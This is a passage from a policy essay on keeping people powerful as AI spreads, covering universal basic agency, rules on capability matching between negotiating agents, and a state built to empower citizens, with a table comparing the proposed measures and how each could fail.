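The right to send an AI agent does little for someone whose agent is poor. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better ones. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that justice requires a fair distribution of the things people need whatever their goals are. In a dispute, this could work like legal aid. An insurer that sends an AI agent to negotiate would pay for a competent one for any employee who lacks it. At $8 an analysis,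 the cost would be trivial. It would be harder to decide what counts as competent, and to raise that standard as the insurer's own agent improves. Sharp and colleagues also warn that a government that guaranteed the service through a single supplier could find it hard to switch to another.

A stricter rule would match the two sides' agents by capability. One commenter on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* wanted the government to give every citizen an equally powerful AI, have these AIs debate in a kind of giant parliament, and ban stronger private ones. The commenter expected that the richest and most reckless teams would otherwise pull ahead. Sharp and colleagues worry that caps on agents' power could hold back innovation, and that redistributing computing power could take it from large projects that benefit everyone.

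Matching is also easy to evade. The insurer could run its best model 1,000 times the night before, then give the finished plan to an agent no stronger than the union's. A rule would have to cover preparation as well as the meeting, and nobody could police that without reading the company's private work. Requiring agents to disclose which model they run on would be much easier. The official would then at least know when she has the weaker agent and should get help.

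### A state that wants its citizens to have power

Kulveit thinks personal representatives help a little, but that people also need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". A state can already act for everyone, which separate advisers would struggle to do. He gives no blueprint, but he favours developing AI's ability to help people coordinate ahead of its other abilities. Under the measures above, such a state would presumably fund a union's adviser even in a dispute with one of its own ministries, and deny officials access to citizens' questions.

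His proposal shares a weakness with the universal representative. Both rely on the state to protect people's influence, but the state needs people less each year. The Intelligence Curse argues that institutional solutions alone therefore won't be stable, because the incentives may change before the institutions are built. It also proposes spreading decentralised technology that keeps people economically useful. Greenblatt doubts that this would gain much time, because businesses already have strong reasons to build such tools and they may speed up automation.

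Kulveit's state and Greenblatt's representatives could support each other. Voters with good advice are more likely to demand such a state, which would stop anyone from making their advisers disloyal. Both would have to start while governments still depend on taxpayers and voters. Small trials needn't wait for a national law. A city could begin by letting residents sign over AI credits to local groups. One person who replied to Greenblatt, and who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, thinks governments are more likely to adopt a new way of coordinating once others have used it at scale.

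| Measure | Non-release | Release lag | Safeguards | Cost and rate limits | Tuning | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned representative for everyone | No | No | No | Yes, if someone pays | Partly | The state makes it loyal to itself |
| Equal access for evaluators and public-interest groups | Yes, for those groups | Yes, for those groups | Yes, for those groups | If donors pay | Partly | Developers favour friendly groups |
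| More frequent release | No | Yes | No | No | No | Testing gets rushed |
| Cap on release lag | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | It forces out unsafe models, or developers relabel them |
| Rights to tune and switch | No | No | Partly | Partly, through competition | Yes | Developers provide poor tools |
| Free subscriptions or credits | No | No | No | Yes | No | Few people sign up, and firms outspend them |
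| Publicly funded models | Partly, as a substitute | No | Partly | Yes | If the weights are public | The models fall behind, or serve the government |
| Rules for dealings between agents | No | No | No | Only with a guaranteed basic service | No | Firms prepare with stronger models |
| A state built to empower citizens | Only through its laws | Only through its laws | Only through its laws | Through its budget | Only through its laws | The state stops needing its citizens first |
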